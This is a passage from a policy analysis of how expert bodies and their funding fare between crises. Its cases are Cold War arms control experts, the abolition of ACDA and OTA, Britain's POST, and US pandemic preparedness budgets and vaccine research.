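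The network of arms control experts grew while the public was paying little attention to the issue. The Federation of American Scientists had existed since 1945, and scientists at MIT founded the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969. Former officials and other specialists set up the Arms Control Association in 1971. In the early 1970s the Ford Foundation began paying for university centers, including ones at Harvard, Stanford and Cornell. Its president, McGeorge Bundy, had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. The foundation probably made these grants because of Bundy's experience with nuclear decisions, since there was little public demand for them.

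Public attention returned around 1980. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* credits contamination from nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups to return to the subject, and the renewal of the Cold War. Experts were not the main reason, but they supplied the demand that people marched for. Randall Forsberg, who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and then studied arms control at MIT, drafted the proposal for a "nuclear freeze", a halt by both countries to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated for a freeze and disarmament in New York in June 1982. The sociologist David Meyer calls the occasions when activists forced officials to deal with nuclear weapons "modest wins" that took extraordinary effort.

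### From a conference paper to the ABM Treaty

The best evidence that experts can get results without much public interest is Adler's 1992 study of the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The treaty was based on the counterintuitive idea that a country can make nuclear war more likely by defending its cities.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The other 100 could still wreck the attacker's cities, so neither side dares to attack. If one side then builds defenses that can stop 100 missiles, it could strike first and escape retaliation. The other side now has a reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to launch the ones it has before it loses them.

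Strategists in Cambridge and at RAND worked out versions of this argument in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In January 1964 two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented it to Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Ruina had recently run the Pentagon agency that researched missile defense, so he knew how poorly the technology worked. The Soviet participants were unconvinced because they thought defending one's own people was obviously good.

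The Americans kept trying, and from 1964 Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, organized regular private meetings between American and Soviet scientists with Ford Foundation money. Some of the Soviet participants were senior enough to report to their government. The argument also reached President Johnson. In January 1967 he asked his current and former science advisers whether the United States should deploy defenses against a Soviet attack, and they advised against it.

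Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, and Kosygin angrily rejected it. A month later the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Soviet leadership urging it to accept the American offer to give up missile defenses. The leadership refused to let him publish an article on the subject. But when formal arms talks opened in 1969, Soviet negotiators were willing to limit defenses, and in May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that allowed each country two ABM sites.

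In Adler's account, a national group of experts worked out the theory of arms control, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and the Soviet government came to accept enough of it to sign an agreement. The process took about eight years. Over roughly the same period, fear of nuclear war almost disappeared from the polls.

### Cost, parity and superpower interest

Adler's study covers a single success, and other explanations for the treaty are also plausible.

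Cost is one explanation for the agreement. In 1967 McNamara spoke of spending $40 billion on a full defense against Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union could add warheads for much less. Another is parity, since Soviet leaders had little reason to accept limits while they were far behind, and by about 1970 they had caught up in land-based missiles. Both governments also had wider reasons to want an agreement. Nixon was running for re-election, and Brezhnev wanted American trade and recognition as an equal.

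These explanations account well for the timing, but less well for the content of the treaty. A government that finds a defense too expensive doesn't need a treaty to decide against building it. Parity is a reason to limit missiles, the subject Kosygin had wanted to discuss at Glassboro. The experts gave each side a reason to care whether the *other* side built defenses, and to promise not to build its own. Soviet leaders may have decided mainly on cost and used the American argument to justify the decision. Only records of their private discussions could show how much the argument persuaded them.

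Many of the experts who opposed missile defenses also opposed another weapon in the same negotiations, MIRVs, which are missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. They had some support in the Senate, which voted 72 to 6 in April 1970 for a resolution urging a halt to deployment. But the United States was ahead in this technology and the Pentagon wanted it. The first American MIRVs entered service that June, and the 1972 agreements did not restrict them. Boyer quotes a researcher at the Stockholm institute as saying that the nuclear treaties had not led to the removal of a single weapons system, except to make way for a newer one. The experts seem to have succeeded when their advice suited governments that already had doubts, and failed when following it would have meant giving up an advantage.

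The public had some part in the ABM decision too. Jerome Wiesner, the provost of MIT, said in 1967 that the public seemed little concerned about missile defense. But when the Army began looking for sites near Boston, Chicago and Seattle, residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and in 1969 Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities. That August the Senate approved the system by one vote. Boyer described the debate as drawing considerable public attention, but thought it was confined mainly to specialists. The few months of local protest were not a revival of concern about nuclear war, but they made missile defense harder to fund and easier to give up in negotiations.

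The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 because he wanted to build missile defenses, and the arms control groups that objected could not stop him.

### Soviet warheads in 1991

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, and by the autumn the Soviet Union was falling apart. It had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, some of them in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his House counterpart, Les Aspin, proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defense budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They dropped the plan in November, when the economy was weak and a Democrat had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania by telling voters that Washington should look after Americans first.

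Later that month Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar tried again with a narrower plan to help secure and destroy the weapons. They drew on a study by Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard's arms control center, which Ford money had helped start in 1973. Carter briefed the two senators at a meeting with William Perry, a former Pentagon official, and the president of the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation that had supported the study. The Senate passed the plan as an amendment, 86 to 8, and in December President George H. W. Bush signed the law, which allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million. By the end of 1996 the three new states had sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia.

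This was a textbook policy window. The Soviet collapse created the problem, the Harvard group proposed a solution, and Nunn and Lugar got around voters' dislike of foreign aid by presenting the money as defense. The proposal was new, since Carter's group wrote its study only after the coup. Before then, the experts had mainly built up knowledge and contacts. They had studied nuclear command and control for years and the senators knew them, so they could write a workable plan within weeks. Several later helped run the program, including Perry and Carter, who both joined the Clinton administration's Pentagon in 1993.

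Public attention helped less than usual. Americans were following events in Moscow closely, but public opinion that autumn was against spending money there. If a few senators had waited for a popular campaign, they would probably have missed the chance to act.

The programs did not last in their original form. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of the experts behind American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, notes that many of the initiatives eventually faltered and that other scholars often blame high-level politics and changing national interests. Russia let the original Nunn–Lugar agreement lapse in 2013 and accepted a much more limited arrangement.

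### MacArthur's withdrawal

Universities and government paid only some of these experts. Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that foundations had "built and sustained" a community of policy academics, activists and research nonprofits. He added that people like him could not have made a career in the field without foundation money.

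The MacArthur Foundation, the largest of these donors, announced in February 2021 that it would make about $30 million in final grants and leave the field at the end of 2023. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its grants to civil society at $100 million between 2015 and 2020, after $460 million over the previous three decades. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, MacArthur's managing director, Valerie Chang, said that the program had always had a time limit and that the decision followed a midpoint review.

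MacArthur reportedly estimated that it had supplied about 45 percent of philanthropic money for nongovernmental nuclear work, most of it in the United States. That may be too high. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists yearly totals from a database of peace and security grants that add up to about $286 million for 2016 to 2020. Even if MacArthur had given all of its $100 million in those five years, its share would have been 35 percent. The two figures may cover different groups, but either share would make the field depend heavily on one board of directors.

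The same totals fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020, before MacArthur's announcement, and to $27.2 million in 2021. This suggests other donors were also giving less, though some of the fall may only reflect multi-year grants, if the database counts the whole sum in the year of the award.

MacArthur tried to ease the effects of its withdrawal. Its *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* says the last grants went to new voices in the field, research on nuclear and climate issues together, and some of the field's key organizations. Carnegie and the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller foundation devoted to nuclear weapons, kept funding the field. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors interested in catastrophic risks, hired the former head of Carnegie's nuclear grants and started a fund for nuclear weapons policy. These efforts did not quickly fill the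 gap MacArthur left. In February 2024, Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported that grantees thought the nuclear field faced the most acute problems of all the fields MacArthur was leaving.

MacArthur also left the field at a bad time. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made nuclear threats that put the subject back on front pages, but the foundation went ahead with its exit as planned. A foundation answers to nobody outside it, so it can ignore thirty years of public indifference and also a return of public interest. A government agency that closed its nuclear program during a nuclear scare would have had to explain the decision to the legislature.

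### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 long-range missiles and bombers, and to carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, discussed a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while the two talked about a new deal.

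If those talks began, they had ended without result by August 5, 2026, when Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026), though Russia has an obvious interest in blaming Washington and had suspended its own participation in the treaty in 2023. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) expected President Trump to raise the subject with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin at a summit in Shenzhen in November, although China thinks its arsenal is too small for it to join such talks yet.

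A lack of money does not explain the loss of the treaty. Keeping its limits for another year would have cost almost nothing, and arms control groups had publicly argued for it, but the US government wanted something else. The groups could not persuade it, just as they could not in the MIRV decision of 1970, when their network was young and well funded.

The shortage of specialists will matter more if governments decide to negotiate. Peskov expects "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations" and wants British and French weapons taken into account, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. A treaty covering five arsenals would be more complicated than any the two superpowers signed. Russia and the United States stopped inspecting each other's bases in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so even experienced inspectors have not done this work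 for six years.

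## Whether legal standing protects a body: two US abolitions

In the 1990s Congress closed two small expert agencies, each with its own statute. It ended the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) by passing a new law. ACDA's 1961 act had given arms control specialists in the US government a position that looked safer than relying on foundation grants. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied science and technology for it, by giving it no money, and the law that created OTA is still in force. Even so, Lewis's figures suggest that a statute helps an agency survive.

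### An agency to argue for arms control

The 1961 act made ACDA's director the principal adviser on arms control to the president and the secretary of state. The agency was to do research, prepare for and run negotiations, and inform the public. It had no power over weapons programs, and the act ruled out any commitment to disarm except by treaty or further legislation.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was valuable mainly because it gave arms control an advocate inside the government. In the mid-1960s, many State Department officials wanted to offer European allies a share in a NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union would not accept alongside a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. ACDA's leaders pressed for the treaty, President Johnson stopped pursuing the fleet, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

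The statute did not protect the people who did this work. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the SALT I agreements, which included the treaty limiting missile defenses. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat whose support President Nixon valued, thought the American negotiators had conceded too much, because the agreement on offensive weapons let the Soviet Union keep more missiles than the United States. In 1973 the White House replaced most of ACDA's senior officials and cut its budget by about a third. Gerard Smith, the outgoing director, had led the negotiating team, but his successor did not. Congress had not changed the agency's powers, so an agency count like Lewis's would show nothing unusual that year.

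Later presidents could also choose directors who doubted the agency's purpose. Kenneth Adelman, who ran ACDA for President Reagan from 1983, called himself a skeptic about arms control. An independent agency is a useful advocate only if the president appoints a director who wants to advocate for its purpose.

### The bargain over chemical weapons

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He wanted to fold ACDA and two other foreign affairs agencies into the State Department. Stephen Ledogar, then the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, later told an oral history project for retired diplomats (ADST, 2016) that ACDA was still separate after the election but "under attack and crippled".

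The agency survived that attack, but two years later Helms had leverage. The Clinton administration badly wanted the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention before it took effect on April 29, 1997. Helms said he would block it unless the administration found a way to reorganize the foreign affairs agencies, according to Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997). On April 18 the administration announced that ACDA would join the State Department within a year and that the US Information Agency would follow a year later. The Senate approved the convention six days later.

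Helms's threat explains the timing, but the agency also had few defenders. The Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* pointed out that two successive secretaries of state, Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright, had wanted the merger, which made ACDA "an easy sacrifice". The Foreign Service Journal (2009) adds that Congress had given the agency less attention since the Cold War, and that some opponents of arms control were glad to silence it. The White House presented the plan as administrative reform. Its fact sheet, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Reorganisation of US Foreign Policy Structure* (1997), promised an end to "bureaucracies originally designed for the Cold War".

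A supporter of arms control could reasonably have accepted this bargain, because the convention may have been worth more than the agency that worked on it. The convention bound most of the world's governments and provided for inspectors, and the agency's experts were going to keep their jobs in another building.

### What the State Department took over

Congress approved ACDA's merger into the State Department in October 1998 as part of a huge spending bill. Government Executive (1998) reported that officials expected neither layoffs nor major savings. On April 1, 1999, ACDA's negotiators, lawyers and technical experts became State Department employees, and the agency's four bureaus became three. Peters and Hogwood's term for this kind of change is succession.

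The experts lost their separate access to the president. Studies since the late 1980s had concluded that independent advocacy was the main reason for having a separate agency, and it was the one thing the merger could not preserve. After 1999 the arms control bureaus reported to an under secretary of state who was also responsible for arms sales and military aid. John Bolton, who held that post from 2001 to 2005, strongly supported withdrawing from the treaty limiting missile defenses. But President Bush would probably have left the treaty whatever an independent ACDA had told him, and he could have appointed a director who agreed with him.

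After ACDA's abolition, the experts also became easier to reorganize. In 2005 the State Department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, and some experienced specialists left. In 2010 it restored a bureau with arms control in its name. In 2025 it combined the two subjects again, during a reorganization in which it laid off more than 1,300 employees across the department. A secretary of state can make changes like these far more easily than Helms could abolish ACDA, for which he needed a treaty, a deadline and more than two years.

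### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because lawmakers depended on the executive branch for technical advice. The officials who explained a new weapon or energy program to a committee were usually the ones asking for the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA's basic function was to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology.

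OTA's founders tried to keep it neutral. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, and the chair alternated between the houses. OTA set out options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. From 1985 Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, and contractors did much of the remaining work. Over its lifetime OTA produced about 750 reports and papers, on subjects from medicine to missile defense.

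A full OTA assessment usually took 18 months to two years. The House is elected every two years, so a committee that asked for a report at the start of one Congress might receive it at the start of the next. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Science Committee, complained in 2001 that reports had too often come well after the decisions they were meant to inform. Defenders replied that OTA also gave briefings, testimony and preliminary papers while assessments were under way.

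Only the board, the director and committee chairs could start an assessment. Ordinary members of the House could read the reports but not request an assessment, so few members had a personal reason to miss the office.

OTA's conclusions also made it enemies. In 1984 it published a paper on missile defense in space by Ashton Carter, the physicist whose later study of Soviet warheads helped Nunn and Lugar. Carter thought a near-perfect defense was too unlikely for the government to base policy on, which undercut President Reagan's new program. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of trying to discredit the program. Three outside analysts who reviewed the paper praised it and advised OTA's director not to withdraw it, but Heritage thought they were biased too. In 1988 Helms, who would later force the merger of ACDA, told the Senate that OTA's work on the subject was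 "both pernicious and distorted".

### The votes of 1995

After the 1994 election, the new Republican majority wanted to show that it would cut its own spending first. Senate leaders planned to take $200 million out of the $2.4 billion legislative branch budget, according to the American Institute of Physics in *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). Closing OTA would provide about a tenth of that and let Republicans say they had abolished a whole agency. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, argued that they chose OTA because its budget was tiny, the public hardly knew it and no organized group depended on it.

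OTA still came close to surviving. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving it into the Library of Congress with $15 million in funding and about 50 fewer jobs. The House rejected this by one vote on June 21. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had closed the vote while two of their members were still trying to vote. The leadership agreed to a second vote the next day, which OTA won. The table also includes later attempts to bring it back.

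| Date | Chamber | Question | For OTA | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 21, 1995 | House | Replace an amendment keeping OTA with Houghton's cheaper version | 228 | 201 |
| June 21, 1995 | House | Adopt the cheaper version | 213 | 214 |
| June 22, 1995 | House | Adopt it, second vote | 220 | 204 |
| July 20, 1995 | Senate | Keep OTA's functions, with $15 million | 45 | 54 |
| June 2016 | House | Restart OTA with $2.5 million | 179 | 223 |
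| July 2017 | House | Restart OTA with $2.5 million | 191 | 236 |
| June 2018 | House | Restart OTA with $2.5 million | 195 | 217 |

The Congressional Research Service's history says that Houghton's amendment failed, but the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) lists the 220 members who voted for it on June 22.

In the Senate, five more votes would have saved the office. Its supporters there included the conservative Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens as well as Edward Kennedy. But Connie Mack, the Republican who ran the Senate subcommittee on legislative spending, wanted OTA closed, and so did his House counterpart, Ron Packard. Both sat on the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills, and on July 27 the committee left OTA out of the combined bill.

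From then on, anyone who wanted to save OTA had to defeat the whole bill funding Congress. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) had warned a week earlier that members were unlikely to do that for one small office unless their constituents complained loudly. Clinton vetoed the bill that October, but his objection was that Congress should not fund itself before the rest of the government. He signed an identical bill in November.

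Members could oppose OTA even if they thought it did good work. "I admit OTA has done a good job," Packard told the House, before arguing that other agencies could do the same work. OTA's supporters also had to find money to keep it, and Houghton's plan took $16.5 million from the Library of Congress. Packard warned that the library would have to cut back its cataloging and preservation, so members who liked both institutions had to choose between them. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote just after the closure that the office "was small, and it got lost in the dust" of the rush to shrink Congress. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes him thirty years later partly blaming the missile defense work.

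### A law without an office

Congress could close the office without repealing the 1972 act. Such an act authorizes an office and sets out its duties, but the office can spend only what Congress appropriates each year. Once the appropriation stopped, the staff left. Repealing the act would have taken more work and saved no more money, and House rules discourage members from using a spending bill to change permanent law.

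As a result, Congress could reopen OTA by appropriating money and appointing a board. But no bill to revive the office appeared in the four years after 1996, and every attempt since then has failed.

OTA's work ended when it closed. Its staff scattered and its board stopped meeting, so Congress lost the people who knew how to produce assessments that both parties would accept. The reports survived in an online archive at Princeton University, and some remained useful for years. Rush Holt, a physicist in the House, was still recommending them in 2006. But the reports could not cover technologies that emerged after they were written.

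### Replacements and revivals

Packard had expected other organizations to take over the work. The National Academies, the private body that advises the government on science, briefly seemed to do so. Congress asked it for 59 studies in 1997–98, compared with about 22 in a normal two-year Congress, but requests had returned to normal by 2001–02. The studies took about 18 months, after the six to nine months it often took to arrange a contract.

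The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has lasted better as a partial replacement. In 2002, seven years after the abolition, Congress had it try one technology assessment, on fingerprint and face recognition at the border. By April 2020 it had produced 16, including a general one on artificial intelligence in 2018. In 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team and planned to increase its staff from 49 to as many as 140. GAO told Duffany that by September 2025 the team had published close to 40 assessments, along with two-page explainers, one of them on AI agents.

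GAO has no board like OTA's, through which members of Congress from both parties jointly chose and oversaw assessments. The team also depends on the budget of a much larger agency. In June 2025 GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that cuts in a House spending bill would force him to shed 63 percent of his staff and scale back work on science and technology. Congress did not adopt those cuts, and GAO's budget for fiscal 2026 stayed roughly level. But Daniel Schuman, who has written a detailed plan for a new technology assessment office, told Duffany that such an office needs its own line in the budget.

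In 2018 Congress ordered an outside study of whether it needed a separate science office. The National Academy of Public Administration reported in October 2019 that Congress should strengthen GAO's team and the Congressional Research Service, and add a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor to help committees hire experts. The panel did not evaluate bringing back OTA. Michael McCord, a panel member, told Congress that its choice not to revive OTA for 25 years raised doubts about whether a revived office would have lasting support. His concern was reasonable, but the argument is circular, because Congress had asked for the study partly to help it decide whether it needed such an office.

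Support for OTA itself has shrunk. Holt's bill to reopen it had 87 cosponsors in 2001 and 65 in 2003. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for OTA, but the final law left the money out. A new bill that year from Mark Takano, a California Democrat, had 51 cosponsors, only one of them a Republican, and the next version had 31. Takano tried again in the 2023–24 Congress, after ChatGPT had made artificial intelligence a major subject in Washington. That bill, the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, had 11 cosponsors, though his office's summary listed AI among the reasons for it.

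In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million for OTA. Thom Tillis, the Republican who had twice sponsored the Senate version, no longer planned to sponsor it. In a Pew poll that September, 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. OTA should have been well placed to benefit from a policy window for AI, since it had a statute in place and several published blueprints for improving it, but few Republicans supported it and its critics could now point to GAO. The cosponsor counts exaggerate the decline in support, because they partly depend on how hard a sponsor works to collect names, and the House votes of 2016 to 2018 show slightly rising support.

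The most recent proposals came from people worried about biotechnology. In 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary body set up by Congress, published two draft bills. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write GAO's team into law and make it permanent. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create the science advisor's office that the 2019 study had recommended. In its fact sheet for the first bill, the commission invited members of Congress to sponsor it.

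### What might have saved them

Both cases suggest that an agency needs a constituency that would notice its loss and complain. OTA served committee chairs, and the 1994 election replaced nearly all of them in the House. ACDA's constituency was the arms control groups, which had little influence over a Republican Senate, and the merger went through almost without comment.

An agency also needs protectors in both parties who have power over its survival. Many Republicans supported OTA, but Speaker Newt Gingrich and both subcommittee chairmen did not, and in 1995 the House had not appointed its half of OTA's board. ACDA's natural protector was a president from the party that had founded it, but he wanted a treaty more than he wanted to keep the agency.

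It is less clear that a separate budget line helps. Without one, an agency's managers can cut a team's funding with little notice, which is why Schuman wants one. But a separate line also made the Office of Technology Assessment an easy target for Republicans in 1995. GAO's team has no line of its own for Congress to delete, though a large cut to GAO could have much the same effect.

The House debate of June 22 suggests that a body is also better protected when Congress needs its work to pass bills. Immediately after the vote on OTA, members considered giving another $1.1 million to the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. A law passed earlier that year required it to estimate the costs that new bills would impose on states and businesses. Vic Fazio, the Democrat who had led the defense of OTA, disliked where the money would come from but thought the office needed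 even more. Members of both parties wanted to fund the office, whose figures they needed before they could pass a bill, whereas no procedure in Congress depended on an OTA report.

### The British office that survived

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is a good comparison because British politicians modeled it on OTA after visiting Washington in the 1980s. They could not get public money at first, so Ian Lloyd, a Conservative MP, turned to a group of politicians and scientists. POST opened in April 1989 with donations and borrowed office space, according to a London School of Economics blog. Both houses of Parliament took over its funding in 1992, subject to review every five years, and by 2001 had made it permanent. They did this by their own decisions, and no act of Parliament protects the office.

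POST had a broader base of support than OTA. EPTA, a network of similar European offices, reports in its *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* that POST's main customers are individual members of either house, and that it has tailored some of its work to their local areas. POST's board has MPs, peers and four outside scientists or engineers. It also had protectors in both main parties, including Lloyd, a Conservative, and Ian Gibson, the Labour MP who argued as chairman for making it permanent. Between Lloyd's time and Gibson's, Labour won the 1997 election by a landslide, the kind of change Lewis found most dangerous for an American agency.

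POST's example suggests that a body is safer if it is cheap and its total cost is hard to work out. POST had little for an opponent to cut. EPTA lists a director, six specialists and two assistants, plus five or six temporary fellows, some of them paid for by outside sponsors. Parliament provides POST's offices and computers centrally, so EPTA could not give a reliable figure for POST's total cost.

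POST has survived although no parliamentary procedure depends on it, so the procedural role that seems to have helped the Congressional Budget Office is not essential. It may have been enough that members found POST useful when an issue suddenly became urgent. According to Science in Parliament (2013), it was well placed to provide analysis when a subject it covered suddenly became a top political issue in early 1999. Foot-and-mouth disease became another urgent issue in 2001, the year both houses made the office permanent.

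A single surviving body cannot prove that these conditions are the right ones. POST differs from OTA in size, cost and the kind of legislature it serves, and any of these differences could explain why it lasted. It has also faced less political pressure, because Parliament sets its own budget with little public argument and no new British majority has come in promising to show thrift by closing one of Parliament's own offices.

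## Whether preparedness agencies keep capacity between pandemics

OTA and POST needed little more than analysts and a library, but a pandemic agency also needs laboratories, experienced outbreak staff, contracts with vaccine makers and warehouses of masks, all of which run down without funding. The United States has tended to fund them after a scare. Congress passed emergency spending after the anthrax letters of 2001, bird flu in 2005, swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 and COVID-19 in 2020. Public interest often faded quickly. In October 2014, 5 percent of Americans named Ebola as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll, and within a few months almost nobody did.

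### Grants that shrink between emergencies

Since 2002 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US federal public health agency, has funded local preparedness through Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants. According to Trust for America's Health (2026), a group that campaigns for public health spending, the grants go to the 50 states, four large local governments, and eight territories and associated states, and pay for work such as laboratory testing and disease tracking. A separate program pays hospitals to prepare.

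The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 added two permanent bodies to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). One is a preparedness office under an assistant secretary, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). The other, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), pays companies to take vaccines and drugs through late trials and into manufacturing. Few companies would do this on their own because pandemic vaccines have few buyers before a pandemic.

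HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that the state grants fell from $940 million in fiscal 2002 to $651 million in 2016, and the hospital program from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million. The table converts these figures to 2024 dollars using consumer prices, adds later budgets and leaves out emergency money. BARDA's row starts in 2014, the first year after a ten-year fund for biodefense purchases ran out.

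| Program | Starting year | Starting budget (2024 dollars) | Fiscal 2016 (2024 dollars) | Fiscal 2024 | Change since starting year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State preparedness grants | 2002 | $1,640 million | $851 million | $735 million | −55% |
| Hospital preparedness | 2004 | $855 million | $333 million | $305 million | −64% |
| BARDA research and development | 2014 | $550 million | $669 million | $1,015 million | +85% |

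The comparison is a little unfair to Congress, because 2002 was a peak and some of that year's money paid for equipment that states needed to buy only once. But the population has grown since then, so the state grants have fallen by about 62 percent per resident. BARDA's budget rose by about a fifth between 2014 and 2016, the years of Ebola and Zika, and rose again after COVID-19. Sceptics would predict these increases, although Congress did not reverse them when the outbreaks ended.

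The yearly amounts also vary. Alabama's grant went from $15.6 million in 2003 to $12.9 million in 2004 and $14.4 million in 2005, according to CDC's *Public Health Preparedness*. A health department cannot easily hire a permanent epidemiologist when its funding changes like this. In 2016 the CDC took about $44 million out of these grants to pay for its Zika response, because Congress had not yet agreed on new funds. Congress replaced the money that September, months after the states had planned around losing it.

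Emergency money arrives too late to prepare for the outbreak that prompted it and is often gone before the next one. According to CDC's *PHEP Timeline*, the agency distributed the last $24 million of one round of pandemic flu money in 2008. Swine flu appeared the following spring, and Congress had to pass another emergency bill.

The CDC's core funding was relatively flat from 2011 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), while consumer prices rose by about 20 percent. Funding increased in 2022 and 2023 and has been level since. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration proposed $5.5 billion, about 41 percent less than the $9.2 billion Congress provided for 2026.

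Parts of the 2006 law expired in September 2023 because Congress had not renewed them, but Congress kept funding the grants and BARDA. OTA, by contrast, had no funding even though its law was still in force.

### Vaccine research before 2020

BARDA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported vaccine research through years when few Americans were thinking about pandemics. They were especially interested in platforms, methods of making vaccines that a company can adapt to a new disease by changing one ingredient. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, for example, carry genetic instructions for a viral protein. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. Once scientists know a new virus's genetic sequence, they can write new instructions within days.

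DARPA wanted this speed to protect soldiers. In 2013 it awarded up to $25 million to Moderna, a three-year-old company with no products. BARDA followed in 2016 with up to $125 million for a Zika vaccine. The epidemic faded before researchers could test whether the vaccine prevented disease, but the project gave Moderna practice in getting an mRNA vaccine into human trials. Meanwhile, scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several universities were studying MERS, a coronavirus discovered in 2012. They worked out how to hold its spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which makes the protein a better target for antibodies.

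This work proved useful in 2020. Chinese scientists released the sequence of the new coronavirus around January 10, and NIH and Moderna had settled on a vaccine design by January 13. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16. BARDA committed up to $483 million to it in April, and regulators authorized the vaccine in December. BARDA had also supported Johnson & Johnson's vaccine platform during its work on Ebola, so in February the two could expand an existing agreement instead of starting a new one.

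Lalani and colleagues estimated in the BMJ in 2023 that the US government had invested at least $31.9 billion in mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, of which only $337 million, about one percent, came before the pandemic. That early money paid for the work that had to be finished before anyone knew the virus existed. BARDA provided $148 million of it, NIH $116 million and the Defense Department $72 million.

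The effect of BARDA and DARPA is harder to judge. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech got their mRNA vaccine authorized a week before Moderna's without development money from BARDA. BioNTech had worked on mRNA mainly for cancer, mostly with private money, so there would probably have been an mRNA vaccine without either agency. But Pfizer and BioNTech used the same spike design as Moderna, and the US government had promised to buy their first 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. BARDA and DARPA probably gave the country a second supplier and saved some time, while the NIH research helped both vaccines.

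Other work on the same problem stopped when interest faded. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Texas, told Congress in March 2020 that his group had manufactured a vaccine against SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but could not get funding to test it in people. BARDA also paid for reserve manufacturing capacity that proved much less useful than it had appeared. From 2012 it supported an Emergent BioSolutions plant in Baltimore that was supposed to be ready to make vaccines in an emergency. In 2021 workers there contaminated millions of Johnson & Johnson doses, and congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses had to be destroyed because of the plant's failures.

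### The masks that nobody replaced

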